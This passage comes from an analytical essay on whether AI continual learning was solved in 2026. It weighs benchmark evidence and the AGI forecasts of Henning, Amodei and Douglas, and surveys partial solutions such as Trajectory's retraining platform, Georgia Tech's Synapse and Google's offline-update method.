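Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provide a more literal example of a frozen model improving another model. The Rio Times reports that they had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small edit probably brought out abilities the model already had, and it did not enable the model to keep learning. But it shows that a language model can find useful changes to another network.

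A critic can accept all this and still argue that AGI requires a different design. Compilers and spreadsheets also help researchers, but they aren't considered steps toward AGI. The indirect route therefore matters only if the help brings the discovery forward by years. On the figures above, the help might have begun to matter in 2026, but it wasn't yet decisive.

### What a score of zero can predict

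Incremental learning has shown little progress from which to forecast. In *Continual Learning*, Henning (2025) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. He argues that forecasters can extrapolate when models are improving at something, but that nobody can predict when an ability will appear while its score remains at zero. If AGI requires that ability, he considers any confident date for AGI "an illusion".

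The score of zero is weaker evidence about progress than it seems. Under the test's rules, a model with frozen weights and no notes would score zero however good it was at everything else. Research on updating weights could advance for years without changing the scores of commercial models, then change them suddenly when a company adopted it.

In Continual Learning Bench, one of the newer tests, the best system with frozen weights gained about a quarter of the improvement that experience could have given it. Henning might object that these systems only store text, since he distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it, but the benchmark gives credit for doing later tasks better, which is closer to what he asks for than simple recall. It can't yet show a trend because it lacks scores for newer models and for people.

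Scores on ARC-AGI-3 began near zero and then rose steeply, and nobody could have predicted that rise from the first results. A score near zero is therefore of little use in forecasting, so Henning's argument counts against confident pessimism as much as against confident optimism.

The 2025 forum essay is an example of the former. It puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Yet it also says that nobody has any idea when researchers will solve one of the necessary problems, learning from video. The two statements can be reconciled if AGI needs several separate breakthroughs. If it needs three, each with an independent 10% chance of arriving by 2032, the chance of getting all three is 1 in 1,000. The chance is a good deal higher if one discovery would help with the others, or if AI speeds up research on all of them.

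Amodei's forecasts are at the other end. He told Patel in February that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. He had a hunch, at about even odds, that within one to three years systems would do a job like video editing as well as an editor with six months' experience. He was at least 95% confident that they would within ten. He said most of this could happen without continual learning, so a delay in solving it would not by itself make his forecasts for these systems wrong.

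### Whether anyone solved it in 2026

Douglas more specifically predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but no leading AI company had announced one by early December. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), published on 2 December, says that the models companies use still don't learn continuously from the organisations they work in and, like new employees, need the same guidance repeatedly. Devotion has an interest in making this claim because it sells a remedy. Its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, blames the way developers design and deploy AI systems more than any fundamental limit of the architecture. Devotion also benefits from this view, since its product works alongside existing models.

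Several partial solutions appeared in the autumn:

- A startup called Trajectory sells a platform that collects feedback on an open model's work and retrains the model automatically. Inc. Russia reports that its customers include the legal AI company Harvey, and that its founders insist on keeping people in control of the training.
- Researchers at Georgia Tech developed Synapse, which has one language model write news articles and questions about new events and trains another on them. Inc. Russia reports that a version of Google's Gemma 3 then answered 79% of questions about invented events correctly, compared with 54% for another method. It was worse than a database search at recalling exact figures such as wind speeds, and nobody has tested it on a continuous stream of real news.
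- Google's researchers compare their method of offline updates to sleep. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* explains that the model would gain small new modules to hold what it has picked up, which should protect what it already knows.

Whether the prediction came true depends on what "solved" means. If a model only has to keep notes and do somewhat better because of them, products did that before the end of the year. A stricter standard is that a model should improve at a job over several months about as much as a new employee does, by whatever means. Nobody has published a test showing this. Voss's six conditions and his demand that the core model change are stricter still. Trajectory's platform comes closest to meeting them, but it trains in rounds and keeps people in charge.

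The middle standard is the fairest for a claim about AGI, because it requires what an employer would want without specifying how the system must work. By that standard, Douglas's prediction had not come true by early December, with less than a month left. In May, Lampinen, whose experiments had favored learning in context, wrote in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that people are still better at continual learning than AI. Companies may have unpublished results, and a missed date is only weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. Amodei's window of a year or two runs until February 2028.
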